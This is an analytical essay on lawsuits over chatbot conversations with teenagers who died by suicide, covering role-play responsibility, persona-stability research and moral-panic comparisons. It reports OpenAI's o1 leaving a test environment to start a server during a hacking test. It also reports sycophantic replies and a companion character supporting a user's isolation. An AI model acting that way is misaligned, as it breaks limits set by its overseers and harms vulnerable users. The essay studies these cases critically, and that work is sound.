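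Großmann offers another explanation, which doesn't assume that the model has goals. No procedure can guarantee that a complex system will behave well in every situation, and with hundreds of millions of users, a model that went badly wrong in one conversation in a million would still do so constantly. This explanation treats the chats as a reliability problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants alignment solved once and for all before development resumes, but Großmann doubts that anyone can do this and expects reliability problems to continue as AI spreads.

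Better evidence for goal-directed behavior comes from outside the chatbot cases. Soares told Mounk about o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems. In a 2024 hacking test, it had to steal a file from a server that the testers had forgotten to switch on. It got out of the test environment, started the server and had it output the file. The Hugging Face attack two years later was much more serious. In both cases, models working on difficult tasks overcame an obstacle in a way their developers had not intended. These incidents support the fourth step far more directly than the deaths do, though they don't explain why ChatGPT was bad at comforting people.

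The argument is also hard to disprove, because continued failures would confirm it and an end to them would not count against it. In August 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky expected companies to eventually make chatbot-induced psychosis less common, and they quoted OpenAI's figure that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of tests designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. But they said such a fix would only hide the weirdness.

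A fairer test would be whether a repair also works on problems it wasn't designed for. If training a model on conversations about suicide also improved its replies about delusions, eating disorders and reckless spending, without any examples of these, the training would probably have changed something general in the model. If each subject needed its own repair, that would favor Soares's prediction of an endless series of patches. OpenAI has the models and data to run this test.

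The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a chatbot that threatened a user and concludes that it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow behavior that could contribute to a loss of human control. That is a reasonable position on the deaths too. They are good evidence that a company can release a model without understanding its behavior, but weak evidence about what a much more capable model would pursue.

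### Early warning or distraction

Some people who care about the families object to using the deaths in this argument. Soares and Yudkowsky say the harm to vulnerable people is "tragic, but that isn't why we're highlighting this case". A parent could reasonably hear that as treating a child's death as an illustration of something more important. Some listeners made the same complaint when Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that nobody had programmed a chatbot to encourage a boy's suicide.

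The other objection is that this claim may help a company avoid blame, since its lawyers would also like a jury to believe that nobody intended the harm. California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack rejected that kind of explanation, and the Raines' insistence that their son's death was no glitch has a similar purpose. If jurors come to think of ChatGPT as a strange organism that its makers could not control, they may be less angry at the people who decided to release it.

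The misalignment diagnosis does not legally excuse OpenAI, however. Strict liability covers unintended defects, and under negligence a company that cannot predict how its model will treat a suicidal teenager has more reason to test it in long conversations and monitor it after release. Soares's account of how little developers understand their models could even help the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI sold a product to teenagers without knowing how it would behave.

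OpenAI could use the same account to argue that no safer design was available, because nobody knows how to remove such tendencies from a model. That argument would be more persuasive if the families were asking only for a model with better values. But a hard stop, a human reviewer or an alert to a parent would work from outside the model, and engineers could add all three without understanding why it replies as it does.

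The two groups want different remedies. Soares wants governments to keep the ability to shut down AI development, but that would not have protected Adam from the version of ChatGPT he was using. The families want safeguards on current chatbots, which would do little about superintelligence. The remedies are compatible, and Soares and Yudkowsky expect patches to make harmful conversations rarer, which is most of what the families are asking for.

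## Who is responsible for a role-played character

Adam Raine talked with ChatGPT in its own persona, which OpenAI designed, so it is clear which company to question about its replies. Sewell Setzer talked mainly with the Daenerys Targaryen character, and several parties shaped its replies. Character Technologies trained the model, somebody wrote the character's description, and Setzer's own messages steered it from day to day. He also wrote under invented names, including Daenero, so both sides of the conversation were partly fictional.

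### Building a character

Character.AI's guide for creators, *character book*, lists four influences on a character's replies: the attributes its creator gives it, training from conversations (such as star ratings), what users enter about themselves, and the current conversation. A language model generates the replies. Character Technologies built its own models at first, but announced in August 2024 that it would make more use of other companies' models (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024).

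| Layer | Who supplies it | What it adds to the character's apparent values |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The company, from a vast body of human writing | A stock of lovers, queens and farewells to draw on |
| Further training | The company | How warm the character is, and whether anything makes it drop the role |
| Description | A user, or the company for its own characters | A name, a temperament and a relationship to the user |
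| Self-description and ratings | The people who chat with it | How it addresses them and, over time, which replies it favors |
| Conversation | The user and the model together | Promises, shared history and private meanings |

Most creators write very little about their characters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) examined the opening messages of 2.1 million characters. Only 33% of the characters had the optional long description (up to 500 characters of text), and 4% had the optional definition (up to 32,000). A character named after a famous queen may need neither, because the base model has already learned about her from scripts, reviews and fan fiction. About a quarter of the characters came from an established fictional world or fan community. The opening messages often gave the user less power than the other people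 in the scene, and toxic relationships were a recurring plot.

These figures support Garcia's allegation that user-made characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, but they are not conclusive. Lee and Joseph collected their data after Setzer's death, the most popular characters may have fuller descriptions than most, and the count may miss definitions that creators kept private. Creators may also contribute more now. According to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, in 2026 the company introduced Lorebook, which lets creators attach histories and backstories to a character.

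The guide also warns creators that if a user changes the subject, the character may "try to be cooperative and follow their lead", and that users' feedback slowly changes its replies. A character can therefore become too agreeable, much as ChatGPT did, whatever its creator wrote.

### Two views of role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is always playing a part. A language model continues text, so if the text begins by describing a friendly expert, the most likely continuation is what such an expert would write. A text that begins with a queen in love will probably continue as a love scene. Each new message adds to the description or overrides it, so a user can lead the model into a different part without meaning to. Shanahan and his colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who works out the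 character as the scene goes on.

They illustrate this with a guessing game. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have chosen one at the start. They think a chatbot doesn't choose a single character at the start either, and that the model has no authentic voice behind the part, so "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, the Daenerys character's declarations of love reflected the conversation so far and the love stories in the training text, not any wish of the model's own.

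The other view is that a company's further training gives the model a lasting character that affects the parts it plays. Shanahan and colleagues do not rule this out, since they deal mainly with models that have not had such training. Lu and colleagues offer some evidence for it. They told Alibaba's Qwen 3 that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba, so it had kept its trained identity while playing the role. When they pushed its internal activity away from the pattern typical of an assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

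Both views have much the same practical consequence for a company. If the model has no values of its own, nothing within the role-play will protect the user, so the company has to do it from outside, with a filter or a rule for ending the scene. If training can produce a lasting character, the company chooses that character's priorities.

### How stable personas are

Lu and colleagues derived their scale, a direction in the model's internal activity, from up to 1,200 answers per character. The direction was nearly the same in all three models they studied, and they also found it in a version of Google's Gemma trained only to predict text. The helpful assistant thus seems to draw on types the model had already learned from human writing, such as the consultant and the coach. *Persona Vectors* (2025), an earlier paper they build on, identified similar directions for single traits, including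 sycophancy, and used them to detect when further training had changed a model's character.

Requests to write in a particular voice moved the models away from the assistant, as emotional conversations did. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. A model's position therefore depends more on what the user has just written than on where it was before, though the conversation also shapes what the user writes. Practical questions, which are rare in a companion-app romance, brought a model back. Qwen, told to play a dealer in inside information, returned to its usual range after several ordinary requests for explanations, and then refused half the time to help with a fake passport.

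Across many roles, the further a model had moved from its assistant persona, the more often it went on to answer a harmful question (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance is not harmful in itself, though, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

One of their conversations resembles what Garcia describes. A simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever, supported the withdrawal and missed what may have been an allusion to suicide. The researchers then replayed the user's messages with a minimum set on the assistant scale:

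$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the direction of the assistant, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the reply's position on the scale and *τ* is the minimum. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 in the direction of the assistant. If the position is already 5 or higher, nothing changes. With the minimum in place, Qwen still comforted the user but suggested contact with other people. When asked to play a dealer in inside information, it still accepted the role but steered the user toward legal alternatives or refused. This suggests that a company could limit what a character will do without removing the character.

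Assigned roles are also unstable. Lu and colleagues cite research in which models stopped following a persona within a few turns, as they gave less weight to their opening instructions. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that instructions about style are not enough to keep a model in character. After ten months, Setzer's conversations had probably shaped the Daenerys character more than its description had. But this is an inference from short experiments with simulated users, and Lu and colleagues did not test any companion chatbots.

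### The last reported exchange

Garcia's complaint, as Judge Conway's order recounts it, describes the days before Setzer's death. His parents had taken him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder but did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found the phone five days later and told the Daenerys character he would come home to it. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it urged him to do so. He died soon afterwards.

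This may not have been his last message. In September 2025 Garcia's lawyers told the court that he had sent the character another message within minutes of dying. They called it the most significant evidence so far that the chatbot had contributed to his death. The message is redacted in the public version of the filing. If it stated his intention plainly, the argument that nobody could have understood him would be much weaker.

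The chatbot could have stayed in the role without giving that reply. The reply did make sense within the story, since a queen whose lover says he is coming home has no reason to be alarmed and knows nothing of a 14-year-old in Orlando. But in an earlier exchange quoted in the complaint, Setzer had promised the character that he "won't", just for its sake, evidently meaning that he would not hurt himself, and had asked it not to hurt itself either. In the same message he called his own world cruel and said he would keep living and trying to get back to the character. A woman who loved him and had heard all this might well have asked what he meant by coming home.

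A careful human writer improvising the queen's lines would have had more reason to stop. The writer would have known that the person at the other end was real, and remembered that he had talked about hurting himself and said he belonged in the fictional world. The writer could have left the story, asked him directly whether he was safe and found someone to help, just as an actor stops a stage fight when a colleague is really injured.

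A careful company could have recognised the danger well before that evening. Garcia told the Senate that her son had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, and that it never told him it was not human or that he should talk to a person who could help. The company also had the record of his use, including when he suddenly stopped and when he returned. It needed only a rule that treated a user's later messages differently once he had mentioned suicide, not software that could work out what he meant by "home".

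If one romance user in 1,000 were in immediate danger, and people in danger wrote about coming home three times as often as others, such a message would raise the chance of danger only to about 0.3%. If the figure were one in 20 among users who had already disclosed suicidal thoughts, the same message would raise their chance to about 14%. A filter that reads each message on its own will miss this difference because it doesn't take the user's history into account.

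Signs of suicidal intent are hard to see in role-play because lovers in stories often talk about parting, dying and being reunited, and a first-person remark may express the character's feelings or those of the boy playing him. Adam Raine's messages were much less ambiguous because he was writing about himself and ChatGPT was not playing a character. Adults who enjoy tragic stories would not want every death scene to end with a referral to a crisis line. That is a good reason to judge a remark by the user's age and history as well as its wording, but it does not justify treating everything in a story as harmless.

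### Who answers for the character

A user who writes a character and publishes it for strangers takes some responsibility for it, and somebody decided that the Daenerys character would be a lover. But Conway's order does not identify who wrote it. Eric Goldman's blog calls it Setzer's own customised version, in which case this argument would make the boy himself responsible. If a stranger wrote it, that person could not follow Setzer's private chats and may have written only a few lines. Creators who mean harm do deserve blame. Harrison Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* reports that weeks after Garcia sued, journalists found characters on the app that were expressly devoted to self-harm. The company that hosted those characters deserves blame along with their creators.

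One candidate is Character Technologies, the company that trained and hosted the character. It helped shape everything except what users typed. It chose the training, decided whether anything would make a character step out of its role, ran the conversation and charged Setzer $9.99 a month for the premium version. Its strongest reply is that it provided a platform for role-play. Lee and Joseph collected more than three million character pages from the site, too many for any staff to supervise all their plots. Users also come for immersion, and the app labelled the characters as fictional.

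This defence works against the claim that the company should have approved every line, but not against the narrower complaint that the platform had no rule for stopping a scene. After Setzer's death, the company introduced a separate model for under-18s, filtered the characters they could reach and added measures to detect talk of self-harm. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use such later changes to prove fault, but can use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. The company bears most of the moral responsibility for how the character behaved, because it was the only party with both access to the conversation and the power to interrupt it.

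Conway had kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a defective component and for allegedly aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology as well as computing power. Conway held that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly. The aiding claim also required that Google actually knew of the danger, and for this Garcia relied on internal warnings about LaMDA. Her lawyers later added a declaration by Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, who had warned in 2020 that programs imitating people could cause "extreme harms".

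Google's spokesman replied that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*). Several facts favor Google. Character Technologies announced in December 2022 that it trained its models from scratch, and it raised about $200 million from outside investors. Google licensed the startup's technology in August 2024, after Setzer's death. Goldman adds that Conway could not yet consider what Google or the startup had done since 2021 to correct the problems.

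Supplying computing power to a startup is a weak ground for blame, even when the service is tailored to the customer. The allegation about intellectual property is a stronger one because, if it is true, Google helped another company release the kind of chatbot that Google had judged unsafe to release itself. The case settled before a trial could decide whether that happened. Shazeer swore that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure, while Garcia's lawyers argued that he had founded the company to get around them.

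Some argue that nobody is responsible, because the role-play was fiction. People have blamed fiction for suicides before. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), one of the cases Conway cited, a mother sued the publisher of the game Dungeons & Dragons after her son's suicide and lost. FIRE sees Garcia's claim as another such case and relies on the free-speech defence. The moral argument is that authors could not write honestly about despair if they had to answer for what the most vulnerable reader might do.

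Unlike a novelist, who writes for everyone at once and cannot hear a reader's reply, the Daenerys character answered one boy, using what he had just written. A closer comparison would be a human game master who runs a story for a single child and has heard that child talk of suicide. If the game master continued the scene, few people would accept the excuse that the queen was imaginary. A story's content can be excused because it is fiction, but whoever runs the story still has to pay attention to the other player.

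### Can a character in role be misaligned?

A chatbot character can behave badly without the model being misaligned. If an adult asks for a jealous queen and gets one, the character's values may be terrible, but the model is doing what the user and the company intended, just as an actor who plays a murderer convincingly is doing the job well.

"Misaligned" makes more sense as a description of the system that produces the character and determines whether the scene continues. In Setzer's case, whether it applies depends on what Character Technologies was trying to teach its model. If the company trained the model to leave the role when a user was in danger and the model stayed in it, the model was misaligned in the ordinary sense. If the company rewarded staying in character and never taught any exception, the model did what it was trained to do, and the fault was in the company's specification.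 The public record does not show which happened.

A character can also fail its user while doing what its company wants. Knox and colleagues list one possible cause of harm as "designing for believability", which encourages users to suspend their disbelief about a companion's feelings. A character designed that way might never break the illusion, even when talking to a suicidal boy, which would make it misaligned with him but not with the company.

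Shanahan and colleagues would object to saying that the model itself wanted anything. They concede, however, that once role-play has real effects, the distinction between acting a part and acting for oneself starts to seem "a little moot". A developer can test the model's behavior without deciding which of the two it is doing. The developer could run the same love scene many times, varying only what the user had said earlier about suicide, and count how often the model left the role to check on them. If it did not do so more often when the user seemed to be in greater danger, the system would be unsafe for vulnerable users even if it played the character well.

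## The charge of moral panic

The families, child-safety groups and alignment researchers disagree about what went wrong in these cases, but all treat chatbots as a serious danger. Some sceptics think the alarm is out of proportion. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* groups Garcia's suit with earlier ones in which parents blamed a song, a game or a television series for a child's death.

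### What counts as a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" widely known with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s. In a moral panic, as Cohen described it, people come to see some group or thing as a threat to society's values. The press stereotypes it, and editors, politicians and religious leaders condemn it and offer solutions. Later the alarm fades, sometimes after changing the law. Cohen thought the fights were real but that the reaction exaggerated them.

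Two later sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, turned the idea into five criteria in *Moral Panics* (1994):

- Concern: many people are worried, and polls, laws or press coverage show it.
- Hostility: they regard those they hold responsible as enemies.
- Consensus: a large part of society agrees that the threat is serious.
- Disproportion: the worry exceeds the actual danger.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and may die down just as fast.

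A sensible reaction to a real epidemic could easily meet the criteria of concern, hostility and consensus, and might even be volatile. The charge of panic therefore depends mainly on whether the reaction is disproportionate.

The psychologist Amy Orben argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that alarm over each new technology goes through the same four stages. People first link a fast-spreading technology to a problem that already worries them, such as violence or depression among the young. Politicians win credit by siding with parents against the industry, but leave it to scientists to find answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the questions earlier researchers asked about the last one. Before they can finish, people start worrying about a newer technology and the cycle restarts.

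Orben opens with the example of radio. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking.

If Orben is right, people will fear a new medium whether or not it is dangerous. Neither public fear of chatbots nor its resemblance to earlier fears is then good evidence about whether chatbots do harm. Orben also notes that by the time a technology's harms are clear, it may be so embedded in daily life that controlling it is slow and expensive, and she does not conclude that governments should simply wait for better research.

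### Dungeons & Dragons

Dungeons & Dragons, published in 1974, is a game in which players act as characters in an imaginary world while one of them, the Dungeon Master, narrates. The scare over the game began in 1979, when James Dallas Egbert III, a 16-year-old student at Michigan State University, disappeared. A private investigator hired by his parents blamed the game. Allison's *The great 1980s Dungeons & Dragons panic* reports that Egbert, who suffered from depression and drug addiction, had in fact gone into hiding in tunnels under the campus. He died by suicide in 1980.

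Patricia Pulling lost her son Irving to suicide in 1982 and blamed a curse on his Dungeons and Dragons character. Courts dismissed her suits against his school principal, who had run the game, and against its publisher, TSR. She founded a group called Bothered About Dungeons and Dragons and made her case on the television programme *60 Minutes*. In 1985 her group and another petitioned the Federal Trade Commission for warning labels on role-playing games, citing nine suicides. The commission passed the petition to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which rejected it, according to The Escapist.

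At the suicide rate of Americans aged 10 to 17 in the mid-2010s, about 4 in 100,000 a year, a million young players would include some 40 suicides a year even if the game had no effect, so nine deaths would not have been surprising. Allison reports that the American Association of Suicidology, the US Centers for Disease Control and Canada's health ministry all looked for a causal link and found none. Carter and Lester (1998), in *Personalities of players of Dungeons & Dragons*, found that 20 men who played the game were no more depressed or suicidal than undergraduates in general, though a sample that small could have revealed only a large difference.

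The religion scholar Joseph Laycock gave a different explanation of Egbert's interest in the game in *When Dungeons & Dragons Cast Its Spell on 1980s America* (Geier, 2025). Egbert was a gay teenager from a conservative family who had started college at 16, and Laycock thought that if the game mattered at all, it was because Egbert "had a lot he wanted to escape from". The possibility that distress leads to heavy use, rather than the reverse, also recurs in research on chatbots. The scare also helped the game's sales, which Geier reports rose from thousands a year into the millions.

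One lawsuit reached a federal appeals court. Sheila Watters of Kentucky claimed that the game had taken over the mind of her son, Johnny Burnett, and driven him to suicide. The trial judge rejected the claim on free-speech grounds. In *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), the Sixth Circuit avoided the constitutional question and ruled that TSR, the game's publisher, could not have foreseen the death, since the boy's own mother had not. The court added that a publisher's only practical way to keep a game from every fragile player is to stop selling it.

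### Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest

In 1985 the parents of John McCollum, a 19-year-old Californian, sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne over "Suicide Solution", a song their son had listened to before his death. They alleged that it contained hidden lyrics urging listeners to kill themselves. A Los Angeles judge threw the case out in December 1986, saying that it "reads more like a novel than a legal pleading", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Claiming Ozzy Osbourne Song Led to Suicide Dismissed* (1986). The California Court of Appeal agreed in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (1988) that the First Amendment barred the claim. Two families in Georgia also sued Osbourne over the song and lost, and the US Supreme Court refused to revive their cases in October 1992.

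After one young man's suicide and another's attempt, their families sued the band Judas Priest, alleging that it had hidden the words "do it" in a song. This case went to trial in 1990 because the Nevada judge had ruled that free-speech protection does not cover subliminal messages. He found that a listener could make out the words, but that they were an accident of overlapping sounds, and that the families had not proved that such a message could lead anyone to suicide.

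Osbourne won because the law protected his lyrics, so no jury weighed what the song had done to its listeners. In one of the suits against him, the court considered the alleged subliminal messages and found no evidence of any, according to Open Casebook's *Willer v. Osbourne*. Only the Judas Priest case went to trial on whether a hidden message could lead someone to suicide. The failed lawsuits cited against the chatbot plaintiffs therefore show that American courts strongly protect expression, but they are much weaker evidence that the parents who sued the musicians were wrong on the facts.

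### *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released the series *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. It follows a teenage girl who leaves recordings for the people she blames for her suicide. Suicide-prevention groups immediately objected that it broke the guidelines on portraying suicide.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, compared monthly deaths before and after the release. After allowing for seasons and the rising trend, they found that suicides among 10- to 17-year-olds were 28.9% higher in April 2017 than expected. They estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year, 58 of them in April. Neither adult suicides nor homicides rose significantly. The researchers included homicides as a check because some other social upheaval might have raised both suicides and homicides.

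Two results did not fit. The researchers had predicted that girls would be more affected because the main character was a girl, but the increase was significant only among boys. The rate was also already above the forecast in March, when the series had been available for no more than a day.

The communications researcher Daniel Romer analysed the same data again in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). He corrected for the long-term trend, which had risen steeply for boys, and for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. The increase among boys in April remained, but it was no larger than the one in March, and the later months showed no effect. The rise among girls in April was small and could have been chance.

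Bridge and three colleagues answered in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* (2020). They pointed out that Netflix had advertised the series to young people throughout March, that one of the boys in the story also attempts suicide, and that their own method had already allowed for the trend. In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), a separate team, Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, had also linked the release to more deaths. Romer replied in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that Google searches about suicide did not noticeably rise until a week after the release, and that messages to a crisis line fell sharply soon after it. He argued that if trailers alone had caused as many deaths as the series, the effect would exceed anything researchers on imitation had proposed.

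Romer's argument about March is more convincing, because a cause should come before its effect and trailers are a weak substitute for 13 episodes. But he did not show that the series was harmless. He thought it probably did more harm than good to vulnerable girls, and that monthly totals were too crude to reveal it. A 2023 review of 27 studies, *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, found that some viewers became more willing to seek help while some vulnerable ones had more suicidal thoughts, and drew no causal conclusion. Freethink oversimplified the research when it reported that researchers had concluded that watching the series did not predict suicide.

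### The argument that chatbots are the next panic

Combined with points that other sceptics make, the argument in Freethink runs as follows:

1. Suicide has many causes, so people easily mistake one conspicuous part of a young person's life for the reason he died.
2. The known cases are few among hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have died by suicide anyway.
3. Those who spread the alarm gain from it. Reporters gain readers, lawyers fees and politicians credit.
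4. Restrictions passed in alarm could cut people off from help and limit lawful speech.

Those who see a moral panic conclude that the alarm exceeds the evidence and that legislators should wait for better research. Freethink makes the first point at length and accuses the press of profiting from fear. Others, including the practitioners who told Cha and colleagues that a refusal could harm a lonely teenager, worry about access to help.

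The first premise, that suicide has no single cause, is true. Netflix used it too, saying that experts agree there is "no single reason" for suicide, according to AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019). But the premise rules out only the claim that a chatbot was the sole cause, and no plaintiff has to prove that.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of harmful conversations, which could be higher or lower. A death leads to a lawsuit only if the family finds the chats, connects them with the death and goes to a lawyer. Some of the families who sue may also be wrong about the cause.

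The third premise, about motives, explains why a story spreads but doesn't show whether it is true. Lawyers do profit from the story, and one firm was still claiming a share of the fees from Garcia's settlement weeks after it was announced. The companies profit from the opposite story. Both sides' motives are a reason to check how each has selected its evidence.

Freethink does check the evidence in one instance, and reasonably reads a reply from the Daenerys character as an attempt to dissuade Setzer. News reports often quoted the character telling him that something he had said was "not a good reason to not go through with it", which sounds like encouragement on its own. But the same reply continued, "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" Freethink also argues that the chatbot took his later talk of coming home literally, which is plausible but does not make the chatbot safe for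 him. It concedes that the chatbot warned nobody, and that a lawyer could argue this was negligence.

Restrictions such as parental alerts and break reminders take little away from anyone, but a ban on all under-18s takes away whatever help the chatbot was giving them. The sceptics' objection applies mainly to measures like a ban.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Song | Dungeons & Dragons | *13 Reasons Why* | Chatbot |
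|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the individual | No | The other players do | No | Yes |
| Retains what the person has said | No | The other players may remember | No | Yes, within a conversation and sometimes between them |
| Can receive a disclosure of suicidal thoughts | No | The other players can, the publisher can't | No | Yes |
| Leaves a record of the exchange | There is no exchange | Rarely | There is no exchange | Usually |

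The biggest weakness in the comparison is that users can tell a chatbot they are suicidal. In Watters's case the judges stressed that Johnny Burnett "was not known to be suicidal", and TSR had no way of finding out. Adam Raine allegedly told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in December 2024, and OpenAI's filter flagged hundreds of his messages. The court's remark about selling the game to everyone or to no one also does not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot company can treat users differently while they are using the product.

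Replies also matter because they differ between users. Every listener heard the same "Suicide Solution", so a claim that it killed one of them had to explain why almost all the others were unharmed. Adam and a student revising chemistry used the same model but read entirely different text. The fact that most conversations are harmless is therefore weaker evidence about Adam's than the fact that most listeners were unharmed was about McCollum.

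The logs also mean that the argument against ChatGPT doesn't depend on a hidden mechanism. Pulling's argument relied on a curse, and the Judas Priest plaintiffs relied on a message that nobody consciously heard. Anyone with the logs can read what ChatGPT wrote to Adam and compare it with what a counsellor would have written.

But transcripts can mislead people about how often chatbots give harmful replies. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people judge an event to be more common when examples come easily to mind, and a chatbot's last messages to a child who died are easy to remember. Lawyers also choose which excerpts to quote. Suppose two users each received 10,000 replies, and 1% of one user's replies and 20% of the other's were harmful. The first user received 100 harmful replies and the second 2,000. Either set would supply more than enough quotations for a 39-page complaint,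 so a reader of the complaints could not tell which chatbot gave harmful replies more often.

The full logs would be enough to answer that question for Adam. But they would not show how many other people had similar conversations and lived, so they are weak evidence about the scale of the problem.

### The five criteria applied

The alarm clearly meets the "concern" criterion for a moral panic. Within two years of Garcia's suit, the Senate had held a hearing, California had passed a law, and Florida and then eight other states had sued OpenAI over its safety claims.

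There is hostility too, but its target is unusual for a moral panic. Cohen's "folk devils", the Mods and Rockers of 1964, were teenagers with little power to answer back, and Orben observes that panics tend to centre on groups such as children, women or immigrants. In the chatbot cases the accused are companies with lawyers, lobbyists and a large public platform, so they can correct an unfair picture far more easily. People who say they depend on a chatbot may need more protection from ridicule than the companies need from hostility.

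The consensus is broad but incomplete. Attorneys general from both parties have pressed the companies, and the two senators behind the GUARD Act come from opposite parties. FIRE and the think tank that published Ambrose's report are on the other side, as is Governor Newsom on one bill.

Disproportion is harder to assess. The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington complained in 1986 that scholars often call a reaction disproportionate without saying what a proportionate one would be. Nobody has measured how chatbots affect suicide rates, so nobody can say how far the public overestimates or underestimates the danger. Particular claims are easier to test. The claim that chatbots have given dangerous replies to suicidal teenagers is not exaggerated, since researchers have repeatedly elicited such replies and OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken. The suggestion of a wave of deaths goes beyond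 the evidence. When a third family sued a chatbot company, the news site Futurism headlined Tangermann's report *AI Chatbots Are Leaving a Trail of Dead Teens*.

Of the criteria for a moral panic, the alarm so far fits volatility least well. It arose quickly, but it has grown for two years and is now leading to laws and trials. That does not rule out a panic, because the scare over Dungeons & Dragons lasted most of a decade.

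Freethink proposes that researchers decide in advance what evidence would show that chatbots harm young people, and then run studies large enough to find it. This is good advice, and the sceptics should accept a similar test of their own claim. But the companies hold most of the data, so waiting for the research is reasonable only if they give researchers access to it.

### Imitation and the reporting of these deaths

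Reporters have reason to be careful whether or not chatbots are dangerous, because publicity about one suicide can lead to others. Suicide researchers call this the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself after being rejected in love. Contemporaries blamed the novel for a series of copycat deaths. Romer, who doubted the finding about *13 Reasons Why*, considers the evidence for imitation strong, especially after news reports.

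After the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, many outlets ignored the guidelines for reporting suicide. Bridge and colleagues cite a study that found 1,841 more suicides than expected in the United States over the next five months, an increase of about 10%, with the largest increase among men. The risk appears greatest for people who identify with the person in the story, and young people may be especially susceptible. Reports do more harm when they romanticise the death, give it one simple explanation or describe the method.

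Stories about people who come through a suicidal crisis may instead protect others. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself.

This evidence counts against sceptics' doubts that a chatbot's words could contribute to a suicide. If a news report can affect people who never met the person who died, months of replies written for one unhappy reader could plausibly affect him. The evidence does not prove that they did, and imitation may work through identification with a real person, which a chatbot does not offer in the same way.

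It is also awkward for those raising the alarm, because coverage of the chatbot cases can easily commit almost every fault that the guidelines warn against. A headline saying that a chatbot drove a boy to suicide gives a single explanation for his death. Sewell Setzer's last exchange with the Daenerys character reads like a scene from a romance, and a reporter who retells it that way presents his death as a reunion. The complaints quote practical information about suicide that the chatbots allegedly supplied, so an outlet that reprints those passages in full gives its readers the same information. Teenagers who also confide in a chatbot are the readers most likely to identify with the two boys.

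Not reporting these deaths would also do harm, since parents learned of the danger largely from this coverage, and so did some of the families who later found similar conversations on a child's phone. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Release of "13 Reasons Why" Associated with Increase in Youth Suicide Rates* describes guidelines that were written for entertainment but suit these cases well. They recommend leaving out the method and telling the audience that help is available and how to find it. A reporter can follow them and still hold a company to account. The advice ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam, to avoid confiding in his mother, can appear in full, because readers need it to judge the product and it doesn't describe a suicide method.
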